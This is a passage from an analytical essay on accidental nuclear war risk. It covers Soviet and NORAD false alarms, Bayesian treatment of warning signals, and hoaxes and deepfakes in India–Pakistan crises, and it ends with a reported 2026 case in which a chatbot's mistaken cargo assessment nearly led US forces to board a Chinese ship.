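American missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Soviet ground radars could not have confirmed the launch until minutes after the satellites detected it. Petrov checked for visual confirmation and then reported to the next command center that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real American attack would have involved a barrage, not five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellites, and the radars showed nothing unusual.

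Petrov contacted his superiors to tell them that the alarm was false, a detail that popular accounts often get wrong. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, writes that Petrov broke protocol by not passing the alarm to his superiors, and that a computer in his place would have followed protocol. Tegmark still has a point about computers, because the software had identified the signals as launches and Petrov overruled it, based more on his understanding of American strategy than on the infrared data.

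It is doubtful that he prevented a nuclear war. Podvig describes several steps that would have had to follow. The command centers of the early-warning army and the air defense forces would probably have evaluated the alarm before or after it reached the General Staff, whose duty officer would have called the political leadership. If the leaders took it seriously, they could have issued a "preliminary command", which allows a launch order to travel to the missiles but does not order a launch. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, partly because its radars could not detect an attack early enough. (Perimetr was less automatic than its reputation, too. According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that it never operated in a mode that would launch without a human decision.)

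These procedures describe what Soviet leaders planned to do, but frightened leaders might have acted differently in 1983. Podvig acknowledges the system technically allowed launch on warning. Russia's published doctrine has mentioned that option since 2020, although he suspects the basic procedure remains the same.

### Normal accidents and redundancy

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In a 1984 book, he argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident, however careful their operators are. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one event follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Other systems have only one of these properties,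 such as a university, which is complex but has time to correct most of its mistakes, or a dam, which is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan applied Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents to nuclear weapons and treated the NORAD alarms as examples. The alarms fit what the theory says about complexity very well. GAO counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in NORAD's system, which eight contractors had worked on under four Air Force offices. Perrow had also warned that safety devices can cause accidents because they add new interactions. The 1979 alarm started with a software test, and the first 1980 alarm started with a message used to check the lines. The alarm of June 6, 1980, came from the search for the fault behind the first.

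The alarms fit the other half less well. Some steps followed almost automatically, such as the bomber crews starting their engines. But the most important link, from alarm to launch, was the loosest. It was not automatic, and officers had time to phone one another and compare screens.

Defenders of the system replied that its safeguards had worked each time. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" because people had correctly judged the false information the machines produced. After the 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that the system corrects errors before they can cascade.

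In October 1979, one of three West Coast radars indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off the coast of Oregon. Odom, who was on the conference call, reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer considered bringing in more senior officials. The officer decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the missile and the predicted time of impact was passing.

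Sagan answered that the outcome also depended on circumstances. If a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, commanders might have been more nervous and launched the bombers. He also thought that officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator instead of the design. That criticism seems partly fair, since the Air Force paid for a separate test facility only after an accident, but its 1980 changes did address the design.

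The successes are too few to settle the argument. If each of the four threat assessment conferences had the same chance of ending in a nuclear launch, that chance could have been as high as 53% and still be statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with four conferences and no launch. Using all 147 possible threats lowers the limit to about 2%, but most of those never came close to fooling anyone. The true chance was presumably far lower than 53%, because officers had independent sensors to consult. That reasoning rests on the system's design, and the number of past successes adds little to it.

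The June 1980 false alarm is relevant to plans to use AI to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data. The same display boards showed both the computed number of missiles and the indications from the sensors, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. Software that merged everything into one assessment could prevent officers from making that comparison. But a well-designed program might have immediately flagged that 2,020 missiles had appeared without any sensor detecting them.

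The alarms give less support to the claim about information overload, because officers handled thousands of routine detections and the errors came from a small number of false messages. Hart and Goldwater had a related worry that the command posts might not have been able to deal with a real attack if stray data had come first.

### How much an alarm should change a leader's mind

The probability that an alarm means a real attack depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a warning system sounds on 99% of days with an attack and 0.1% of days without one. Even a system this accurate would raise a false alarm about once every three years.

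If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, then out of a billion such days, 1,000 would have an attack, and the alarm would sound on 990 of them. It would also sound on about a million of the days without an attack, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

If the chance of an attack on any given day in a severe crisis were 1%, then 1,000 out of 100,000 such days would have an attack, and the system would correctly raise an alarm on 990 of them. It would also raise 99 false alarms on the other 99,000 days. So 990 out of 1,089 alarms, or 91%, would be real, even though the system works as well as before.

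By Bayes' theorem, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99/0.001, or 990. A second alarm multiplies them by 990 again only if it is independent of the first.

| Evidence | Chance of attack, ordinary day | Chance of attack, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | 1% |
| One alarm | 0.1% | 91% |
| Two independent alarms | 50% | 99.99% |
| Two reports of the same alarm | 0.1% | 91% |
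| One alarm, but a second independent sensor shows nothing | 0.001% | 9% |

If one forged source produces two reports, the second adds no evidence. A leader who mistakes them for independent alarms on an ordinary day will think the chance of an attack is 50% when it should still be 0.1%. In November 1979, several command posts saw the same false attack on their screens, but their displays together amounted to one piece of evidence. It was much more informative that the satellites and radars had detected no attack.

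Even a small chance of a shared failure makes two alarms much weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose that a single fault or forgery sets off both systems on one day in 10,000. Nearly all double alarms would then come from the shared failure, and two alarms on an ordinary day would imply about a 1% chance of attack instead of 50%.

A forger would do best to wait for a crisis, when a single alarm might be enough to convince leaders of an attack. Leaders should therefore expect more forgeries during a crisis. If forgeries raised the share of crisis days with a false alarm from 0.1% to 1%, the probability that a single alarm signaled a real attack would fall from 91% to 50%. Leaders who account for the higher risk of attack in a crisis, but not the higher risk of deception, will be too confident that an alarm is real.

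In the crisis case, if a second sensor detects nothing, the chance that an attack is real falls from 91% to 9%. This check works only if the sensor would have detected a real attack by then, which a radar would not in the first few minutes. Even a 91% chance is a poor basis for launching, because it leaves a 9% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a model of how a false alarm could start a war between the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that have to happen together, and assumed that false alarms occur at random with a constant average rate. They combined this rate with the chance of a crisis and the chance that leaders would launch in response. Their 90% interval for the yearly probability of such a war ran from a small fraction of 1% to several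 percent.

The weakest part of the estimate is the chance that leaders would launch, since no leader has ever launched nuclear weapons in response to an alarm. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much the risk depends on that chance. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is about 2.7 a year. If the two countries are in a severe crisis 2% of the time, an alarm of this kind will coincide with a crisis about once in 19 years. The risk is then about 0.005% a year if leaders would launch one time in a thousand, and about 0.5% if they would launch one time in ten. We cannot tell from the historical record which is closer. Podvig's account of the Soviet launch procedure would support a very low chance for the Soviet side.

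It is also unclear which alarms to count. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, and that NORAD's commander had no confidence in any of them. That is about 0.4 a year, while Hart and Goldwater's possible threats came to 98 a year, roughly 250 times as many. A modeler who uses the larger number must assume a much smaller chance that each alarm leads to war.

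Baum, Barrett and Robert de Neufville built a broader model in 2018, with 14 ways a nuclear war could start and a list of 60 historical incidents. They did not calculate a total probability, which was probably wise. Tegmark reports guesses for the yearly risk of human extinction ranging from 1 in 10,000 to more than 1%, but gives no method for choosing among them.

In a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, the median nuclear expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Forecasters with strong track records gave 1%. Spread evenly over the period, these are about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Both figures are informed judgments and cover deliberate as well as accidental wars, so they are not estimates of the risk from false alarms.

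None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Tegmark thought that AI would probably have a significant effect on the risk of accidental war but did not know in which direction. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested the question more directly, but they measured opinions about the risk. In their survey experiments, members of the British public thought that a nuclear threat was more likely to lead to accidental use if an automated launch system backed it, but Members of Parliament did not. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to compare false alarms, missed attacks and human corrections in the same warning system with and without AI, using test data that governments do not publish.

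## False messages in crises involving Pakistan, 2008–2025

Officers who dealt with false alarms at NORAD could check their screens against satellites and radars, but a president who hears a threat over the phone has no such instrument. Pakistan, which has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, has faced false messages in three well-documented episodes. In 2008, an impostor frightened its president. In 2016, its defense minister made a nuclear threat in response to a fake news story. In May 2025, the only episode in which AI played a part, Pakistan and India fought for four days while millions of people watched online reports of victories that never happened.

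### The hoax call after the Mumbai attacks

On November 26, 2008, gunmen from Pakistan attacked Mumbai, India, and killed more than 160 people over the following days. Late on November 28, a man phoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. According to Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story, senior staff put the call through without checking who he was, because of the tension over Mumbai. Zardari was conciliatory, but the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan immediately acted against the people behind the attack.

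Many in the president's office concluded that India was preparing for war. Officials advised the prime minister to return to the capital and sent a plane to bring Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, home from a visit to Delhi. The air force went to its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. A security official told journalists that Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Another official denied that this was panic and said that "it was not possible to take any chances."

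A wire report in the Taipei Times (2008) said nuclear-armed Pakistan had put its forces on high alert, and a diplomat confirmed the story. The details concern the air force, although the description sounds like a nuclear alert. Dawn did not report any change in the readiness of nuclear weapons. India does not seem to have responded in kind. Its foreign secretary told the American ambassador on November 29 that "no one is mobilising," according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, which draws on leaked American cables.

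Pakistan's request for help from Washington exposed the hoax. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, phoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask about the threats, and he told her he had not spoken to Zardari. By late Saturday, about a day after the hoax call, the crisis had eased.

The United States was on good terms with both governments but still needed six days to determine whether Mukherjee had phoned Zardari. On December 1, an official in India's foreign ministry told American diplomats that he had. India's national security adviser contradicted her the same day, and she corrected herself on December 3. The ambassador suspected that she had misinterpreted notes that Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari called. In his cable of December 4, which Scoop's *Mumbai Terror Attacks* (2008) reproduces, he concluded that Mukherjee had not made the call.

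#### Who made the call

A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* cited unnamed investigators who said the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant then in prison over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. They said he had used a smuggled mobile phone with a British SIM card. Intelligence officers raided the jail in Hyderabad, in southern Pakistan, the next morning and found two phones and more than a dozen SIM cards.

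This account is plausible but not certain. A prisons official confirmed on the record that Sheikh had phones and SIM cards in the Hyderabad jail, and the Indian diplomat Bisaria also names Sheikh as the caller. But Pakistan's military spokesman did not believe the story, and in *Omar Saeed Sheikh*, a writer for the Pakistani magazine Newsline describes at first taking it for an absurd fantasy. The Hindu reports that Sheikh was in a Karachi prison at the time, not in Hyderabad.

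If the investigators were right, Sheikh tried to contact officials in three governments that night. He first called Mukherjee's office and claimed to be Zardari. The operator began to verify this and told him that the minister would get in touch. Sheikh then reached Zardari and the head of Pakistan's army, General Ashfaq Kayani. He also tried to reach Rice, but American security checks stopped him.

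Pakistan had a similar procedure, which required staff to write down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry, involve the embassy and call back. Dawn's sources said that the president's staff did none of this. Dawn (2008) reported the next day that the information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted officials had verified the call under an established procedure. If she was right, officials followed the procedure and still failed to detect an impostor.

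Pakistani officials had cited a Delhi number on the caller ID as evidence that someone in India's foreign ministry was responsible. According to the investigators, the ministry had made that call to check on Sheikh's first call. An Indian safeguard may therefore have made the hoax more convincing, much as NORAD's line-testing messages produced the false alarm of June 1980.

The impostor did not need to be a good mimic, because Zardari had little reason to know how Mukherjee sounded on the phone. In *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), Mukherjee said he had spoken to Zardari only once, in Islamabad that May. A cloned voice would help an impostor more with leaders who talk regularly, but calling back on a known number would expose both a human mimic and a cloned voice.

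#### A rival explanation

NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab* reports Rice's different account of the crisis, from her memoir. A White House aide told her that India had warned Pakistan of war. She called Mukherjee several times without success and began to fear that he was avoiding her. When he called back, he was campaigning in his constituency, and he asked whether he would be there if India were about to start a war.

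Mukherjee told Rice that Qureshi had misunderstood some stern words in a genuine phone call between the two ministers. Mukherjee had said that Pakistan was leaving India "no choice but to go to war." The American cable gives a milder version, in which Mukherjee read from prepared notes and made no threat. Qureshi said publicly that he had heard no threat.

The hoax may therefore have been only part of the cause. Mukherjee and Qureshi spoke on the evening of November 28, so Pakistan's leaders could have received a harsh message from the real minister and a harsher one from the impostor within hours of each other, and each message would have made the other easier to believe.

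Even so, this case is better evidence for the danger from third parties than Johnson's fictional scenarios. One man, apparently with a phone and no government behind him, got a false threat through to the president of a nuclear state and helped to put its air force on alert. He did it without AI, and the alert was still several steps from nuclear use. Pakistan's leaders would have had to decide to attack, or India to strike first out of alarm, and the fighting would then have had to become nuclear. A phone call through Washington stopped the hoax, but nobody had set up that call as a safeguard. Pakistan later added more checks on such calls.

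### The fake Israeli threat of 2016

In December 2016, a website called AWD News published a false story in which Israel's defense minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops to Syria. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it and replied on Twitter on December 23 that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too" (The Express Tribune, *Khawaja Asif directs nuclear threat at Israel after reading fake news*, 2016).

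The story was a poor forgery that attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had resigned as defense minister in May, according to Dunya News' *Khawaja Asif makes nuclear threat against Israel*. Avigdor Lieberman had replaced him by then. The next day, Israel's defense ministry told Asif on Twitter that the report was entirely false. NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences* reports that Asif deleted his tweet and that the two countries smoothed the matter over.

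Lee Foster, an analyst at the cybersecurity company FireEye, later said that AWD News belonged to an Iranian influence operation that the company had uncovered on Facebook, according to an Express Tribune report citing the American site ThinkProgress. If so, a third state had provoked one nuclear power into threatening another. There is no sign that the Iranians expected Asif to read the story or wanted a war. The operation seems to have published a provocative story that a member of Pakistan's cabinet happened to read, unlike Kahn's plotters, who chose their victims and planned the outcome.

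Nobody has reported that Pakistan or Israel moved forces or changed its nuclear readiness. The two countries do not share a border and were not in a crisis with each other, and a minister's tweet is not an order to anyone. NTI worries that the same mistake during a diplomatic crisis might end worse. That seems right, mainly because the other side would have to work out whether the minister's threat was policy. The episode also shows that an official with access to classified intelligence can still be fooled by false news if he reacts before asking anyone about it.

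### The conflict of May 2025

Far more false material circulated in 2025, and researchers measured some of it. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, sets out the main events of the crisis. The table lists these events alongside some of the false reports that appeared at the same time.

| Date in 2025 | Events | False reports |
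|---|---|---|
| April 22 | Gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blames Pakistan, which denies involvement | |
| April 23–24 | India suspends a treaty on shared rivers and downgrades relations. Pakistan signals similar steps | |
| May 1 | | In a deepfake, Donald Trump threatens to "erase Pakistan" |
| May 7 | India strikes nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir | Indian accounts announce a coup in Pakistan |
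| May 8–9 | Both sides report missile, drone and artillery attacks | Karachi's port is in ashes, and a Pakistani general admits losing two jets |
| May 10 | Pakistan launches a larger operation. Hours later, Trump announces a ceasefire | |
| May 12 | India's air force denies hitting a Pakistani nuclear site | Several accounts report a radiation leak in Pakistan |

#### AI and ordinary fakes

Most of the deception used old techniques. In *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, a study for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate in Washington, Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 posts from several platforms and found that the most common technique was recycling pictures and videos. Users presented images of bombing in Gaza as Indian strikes on Pakistan, and an old video from Indonesia as a Pakistani attack on an Indian base. Others added captions and patriotic music to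 clips from military video games.

*Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by ISD, a London institute that studies extremism and disinformation, measured the reach of some posts on X. The table combines its figures with those of Khan, Raj and Khan.

| Post on X | Material | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Rawalpindi's cricket stadium in ruins | AI image | 9.6 million |
| Attack on Karachi's port | Real footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia | 2.9 million |
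| Pakistani government video promising retaliation | Montage with a video game clip | 2.4 million |
| Pakistani jets shot down over India | Flight simulator | 2.2 million |
| Karachi's port in ashes | Written claim | 2 million |
| Indian forces destroying Pakistani drones | Video game | 1.6 million |
| Indian jet shooting down a Pakistani one | Video game | 1.3 million |
| Drone strike on Rawalpindi's stadium | AI image | 1 million |
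| Pakistani general admitting the loss of two jets | Real footage with an AI voice | 824,800 |
| Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" | AI-altered video | 793,300 |

Eight of these posts reached at least a million views (a view means only that the post appeared on a screen), and two of the eight used AI images. Those two account for 46% of the eight posts' views, but almost all of that comes from one picture of a stadium. Without that picture, AI's share falls to 7%. The researchers looked for posts that had already attracted attention, so these figures are no basis for estimating how much of all false posts was AI-made.

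A deepfake that appeared on May 8 seemed to show Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, regretting the loss of two fighter jets. It reached fewer people than the stadium fake but may have mattered more. News18 Bangla broadcast it, and the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal published it as an official admission. They later removed or rewrote their stories, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video*.

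Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, searched for matching images and found the original footage, a press conference from December 2024. The forger had replaced the sound. One detection tool rated the audio 99% likely to be AI-generated and the pictures only 3%. The day after the video appeared, Chatterjee reported in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* that Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, had confirmed that the voice was artificial and noticed that the lips did not match it.

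Unlike old footage, a wholly synthetic picture such as the one of the stadium has no original for a fact-checker to find, although someone in Rawalpindi could have checked the stadium in person.

#### Who spread the fakes

The false story of an attack on Karachi's port spread widely without any AI. At least ten Indian news channels reported the attack based on social media claims, according to ISD. Several outlets illustrated it with a photograph of a 2023 naval drill, and an Indian government minister, Kiren Rijiju, reposted it. On May 9, the port's own account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike. The port later blamed a hacker. Posting false news from an official account was probably the most dangerous technique in the conflict, because anyone who checked the rumor with the obvious source would have found confirmation.

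Other broadcasters, including Zee News and News18 India, falsely reported that Pakistan's army chief had been arrested and that India had captured Islamabad. Indu Tiwari, a legislator from India's governing party, shared Turkish footage as proof that India had captured a Pakistani pilot. The Pakistani government's official account posted the video game clip, and several Pakistani television channels ran unverified reports with misleading pictures.

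The Jaipur Dialogues, a Hindu nationalist account with more than 460,000 followers, openly told partisans to spread anything that harmed Pakistan, "true or false." *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* recorded about 1,100 posts containing disinformation, hate speech or AI-made content. Most came from Indian accounts, though the researchers had better access to some platforms and languages than others. Pakistan lifted a long ban on X during the fighting. Media in both countries described this as a way to counter India's account of events.

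Arab News' *No truce in India-Pakistan disinformation war* reports that India's government told X to block more than 8,000 accounts and that government fact-checkers refuted over 60 claims, many of them about Pakistani victories. But Article 14's *In India-Pakistan conflict, the right wing owns, justifies, tells everyone to spread* argues that officials corrected false reports of attacks on India but not other falsehoods. Selective correction may keep the public calm, but it also gives the rival less reason to trust the government's next denial.

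The known culprits were mostly citizens, journalists and officials of the two countries at war. These cases are good evidence that fakes have become cheap to make, but only weak evidence that outsiders use them to start wars. Nobody has publicly identified the person who took over the port's account.

### The radiation leak that did not happen

The most worrying rumor was that India had hit Kirana Hills, where analysts believe Pakistan stores nuclear weapons or material. The hills are about 10 kilometers from the city of Sargodha, and the speculation began after India struck an air base at Sargodha.

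Around midnight on May 12, several prominent Indian accounts published almost identical posts about a medical emergency caused by radiation. Khan, Raj and Khan found that the hospital photographs dated from the COVID-19 pandemic. Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* examined a forged memorandum that supposedly came from Pakistan's climate ministry and confirmed a leak. On May 15, Rediff's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025) reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, said it knew of no leak from any Pakistani facility. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who had directed India's air operations, denied that India had hit the hills.

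The denial may have been too broad. In August 2026, General Anil Chauhan, India's former defense chief, said a stray weapon could have landed at Kirana Hills. India had sent loitering munitions, small drones that circle in search of a target and then dive into it, to look for radars around Sargodha. They could fly for about two hours, and Chauhan suggested that one had found nothing and come down on a hill. According to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026), Chauhan still maintained that India had not targeted the site, and Pakistan rejected his suggestion and said no strategic asset had been damaged.

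The radiation leak was false, but the rumor of a strike may have been partly true. A real weapon that hits a nuclear site by mistake is much more dangerous than a forged memo about a leak. Pakistan's commanders could check for radiation, but they could not easily tell whether a drone had strayed or India was testing its ability to destroy their arsenal. The leak story appeared two days after the ceasefire, so it did not influence the fighting.

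### Did any fake change a military decision?

No public evidence shows that a false message changed a military decision in May 2025. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* claims that disinformation brought India and Pakistan close to miscalculation, but it does not identify any commander who acted on a false message or any order that resulted from one. Governments keep such deliberations secret, so an undisclosed case is possible.

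The content of the fakes is one reason to doubt that they had much effect on senior leaders. Most described damage that had supposedly already happened, which the government with the best reason to care could easily check. Pakistan, for example, knew whether Karachi's port had been destroyed. The impostor in 2008 and the story about Israel instead described what a rival intended to do, which is harder to check because it can't be photographed.

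The coup rumor falls somewhere between these. Indian leaders could not see for themselves who commanded Pakistan's army, and if they had believed that its chief was under arrest, they might have worried about who controlled the country's nuclear weapons. There is no sign that they believed it.

Both governments stopped fighting on May 10, while the fakes were still spreading, which suggests that public excitement did not force them to continue. Invented victories may even have made it easier to stop. A Pakistani who thought the air force had humiliated India, or an Indian who thought Karachi was in ruins, had less reason to demand more fighting. This is a guess, and the opposite effect is possible, since people who think they are winning may want to keep fighting until the other side is defeated.

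The war with Iran in early 2026 followed a similar pattern. After an American strike on Iran, fake videos showed attacks on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and one X user claimed that missiles had sunk it. US Central Command replied that the missiles "didn't even come close," according to GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* (2026). American commanders could find out whether the ship was afloat without relying on X. A video of an Israeli fighter being shot down, which had millions of views on TikTok, came from a video game.

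### What experiments and surveys can tell us

Researchers have counted false posts more often than they have measured how those posts affect people's willingness to fight. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* states that it does not measure any direct effect on public opinion.

A nationally representative phone survey by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2022) found that many Pakistanis held false beliefs about their country's military capability. People with more political knowledge were more likely to believe some kinds of misinformation, so following the news closely may not protect officials from it. However, the survey took place in an ordinary period and cannot show how fakes affect opinion during a crisis.

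An experiment could better show whether fakes increase public pressure for retaliation, though not whether leaders give in to it. *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism* (2025) describes simultaneous face-to-face experiments in Punjab, Pakistan, and Uttar Pradesh, India, that tested whether correcting rumors reduces support for mob violence. A similar study of war might show one group a fake strike video, another the same video with a correction and a comparison group an unrelated clip, then ask all of them about retaliation. If half the comparison group favored retaliation, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

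NATO has tried something similar with military staff. In an exercise in late 2025, the company Reality Defender inserted deepfakes into realistic war scenarios and found that experienced planners were susceptible, GovConWire reports. The company sells software that detects deepfakes. The report gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell how many planners made a worse decision, or how much worse. Planning staff also work several levels below the people who could order a nuclear strike.

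### Overloaded analysts and classified channels

AI fakes are worrying even if no president believes one. An essay excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* argues that deepfakes, invented eyewitnesses and altered satellite data overload analysts, who must take each plausible lead seriously, and leave leaders less time to decide.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a team receives 60 leads a day and can check 80. If a crisis adds 40 fakes a day, the team falls behind by 20 leads daily, and after four days it has a full day's work waiting. Software that correctly discarded half the fakes from the first day would prevent the backlog. A modest number of fakes can therefore do no harm or a good deal of harm, depending on how busy the team already is.

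In 2025, fakes did spread faster than volunteers and journalists could check them. Only 73 of the 437 X posts that Khan, Raj and Khan examined had a Community Note, a correction written by other users, although 179 came from verified accounts. X's chatbot, Grok, sometimes took days to verify a claim. But nobody has shown that intelligence analysts in either country had the same trouble. Analysts can ignore further copies of the stadium picture once they have checked the first, and they have little reason to investigate a video game clip of a battle that their own radars did not record.

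The record only partly supports skeptics' argument that leaders rely on classified channels and that fact-checkers soon expose fakes. Classified channels were available in 2008 and 2016, but Zardari's staff let the impostor bypass them, and Asif reacted publicly to a false story on a website. In 2025, governments could get information from sensors, pilots and local commanders, and there is no evidence that any top leader preferred social media.

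Corrections have usually taken about a day. Rice had Mukherjee's denial within a day, Israel answered Asif the next day, and the first fact-checks of the general's deepfake also took a day. The Philadelphia footage had a Community Note within 40 minutes, but the Pakistani government's video went more than 20 hours without one, and the original claim about Karachi's port never received any. A day is usually fast enough while diplomats are still talking, but not once leaders believe that missiles are on their way. None of these episodes reached that point. For slower crises, the best defense is still the procedure that Zardari's staff skipped, which is to call back on a number already known to be genuine or use an established hotline.

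## The AI-generated intelligence report on a Chinese ship, 2026

The fakes of May 2025 reached millions, but apparently no commander acted on one. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a chatbot's false conclusion had a much greater effect because an intelligence analyst put it in an official report. US forces were about to board a Chinese ship when officials discovered the mistake. Nobody has reported that an outsider planted the error, so the case is relevant to the claims about overload and complexity but barely to the one about third parties.

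### What CNN reported

CNN first reported the incident on September 18, 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and generated the conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

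The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product. Commanders started preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and cancelled the interception. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

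Accounts differ on who caught the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst, but this is almost certainly a misreading. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's text at length, in which "officials" "dug deeper into the report" that the analyst had put together. So the analyst missed the error, and people who handled the report later found it.

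The whole story depends on four anonymous sources, and some details have fewer behind them.

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| The false report led the military to plan an interception | 4 |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | 2 |
| Military aircraft were in the air | 2, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | 1 |

Schuler writes that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that they declined to comment. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately answer the news agency AFP, whose report appears in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon does not seem to have confirmed or denied the episode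 since. The story is unlikely to be invented because it has four sources, but people who leak a story like this may want to slow the military's adoption of AI and have some reason to make it sound dramatic.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear why officials took a second look and what the chatbot answered. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, which implies that the chatbot made the components up. In that case, anyone who compared the answer with the manifest should have noticed. If the manifest instead listed a pump or valve with both civilian and nuclear uses, and the chatbot gave the alarming interpretation, the error would have been much harder to catch, and a human analyst might have made it too.

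American intelligence had made a very similar mistake without AI in 1993, when the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US warships and aircraft followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched its cargo in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. One false report about a Chinese ship is therefore weak evidence that AI makes such errors more common.

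### How far this was from nuclear war

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry worries about imaginary disasters while ignoring this one, which he thinks could have led to human extinction. The episode did deserve more attention, but he overstates the risk of extinction. The word "nuclear" in the story refers to the supposed cargo. No one has reported that either country changed the readiness of its nuclear forces, or that the false report entered a nuclear warning system.

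For the incident to lead to nuclear war, the boarding would have had to go ahead and end in deaths, or in a seizure that Beijing could not tolerate. China would have had to respond with force, perhaps in waters where its navy is stronger. The fighting would then have had to grow until one government was frightened or desperate enough to use a nuclear weapon.

Past incidents suggest that the early steps are far from automatic. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an intelligence error and killed three people. In 2001, a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American surveillance plane. China protested angrily both times but did not retaliate militarily. Its military is much stronger now, and the United States was already fighting a war in the region in 2026, so these precedents are only partly reassuring.

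Unlike a missile launch, a boarding would also have exposed the mistake, because sailors who opened the containers would have found no nuclear components. By then the two governments would have had a serious quarrel, but they could have settled it with an apology or compensation.

It is harder to judge how reassuring the cancellation is. A designed safeguard worked, though very late, if American forces always review the underlying intelligence before boarding a foreign ship. But if one official just happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had occurred before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets, which makes it more plausible that this error was caught by luck.

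People asked the question, sent the report and ordered the operation, so a rule that keeps a human in charge of every decision would not have prevented it. Biddle would probably agree, as would Singer, who expects humans rather than AI to start any nuclear war.

### How a guess became a finding

In the usual explanation, an analyst has more material than anyone could read, gives it to an AI and gets back a report that looks finished. Others then pass it on without the caveats a rough draft would have included.

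US intelligence standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain how uncertain they are. Analysts can do this only if they know where the doubts lie. An analyst who has not followed how the chatbot reached its answer does not know, and software that formats the report can add or omit cautious phrases regardless of how uncertain the claims are. Commanders who read the report cannot tell whether the claim about nuclear components rests on the secret intercepts or a public website. This resembles the process Shanahan described in 2025, in which a chatbot's text passes into broader assessments until nobody remembers where it came from.

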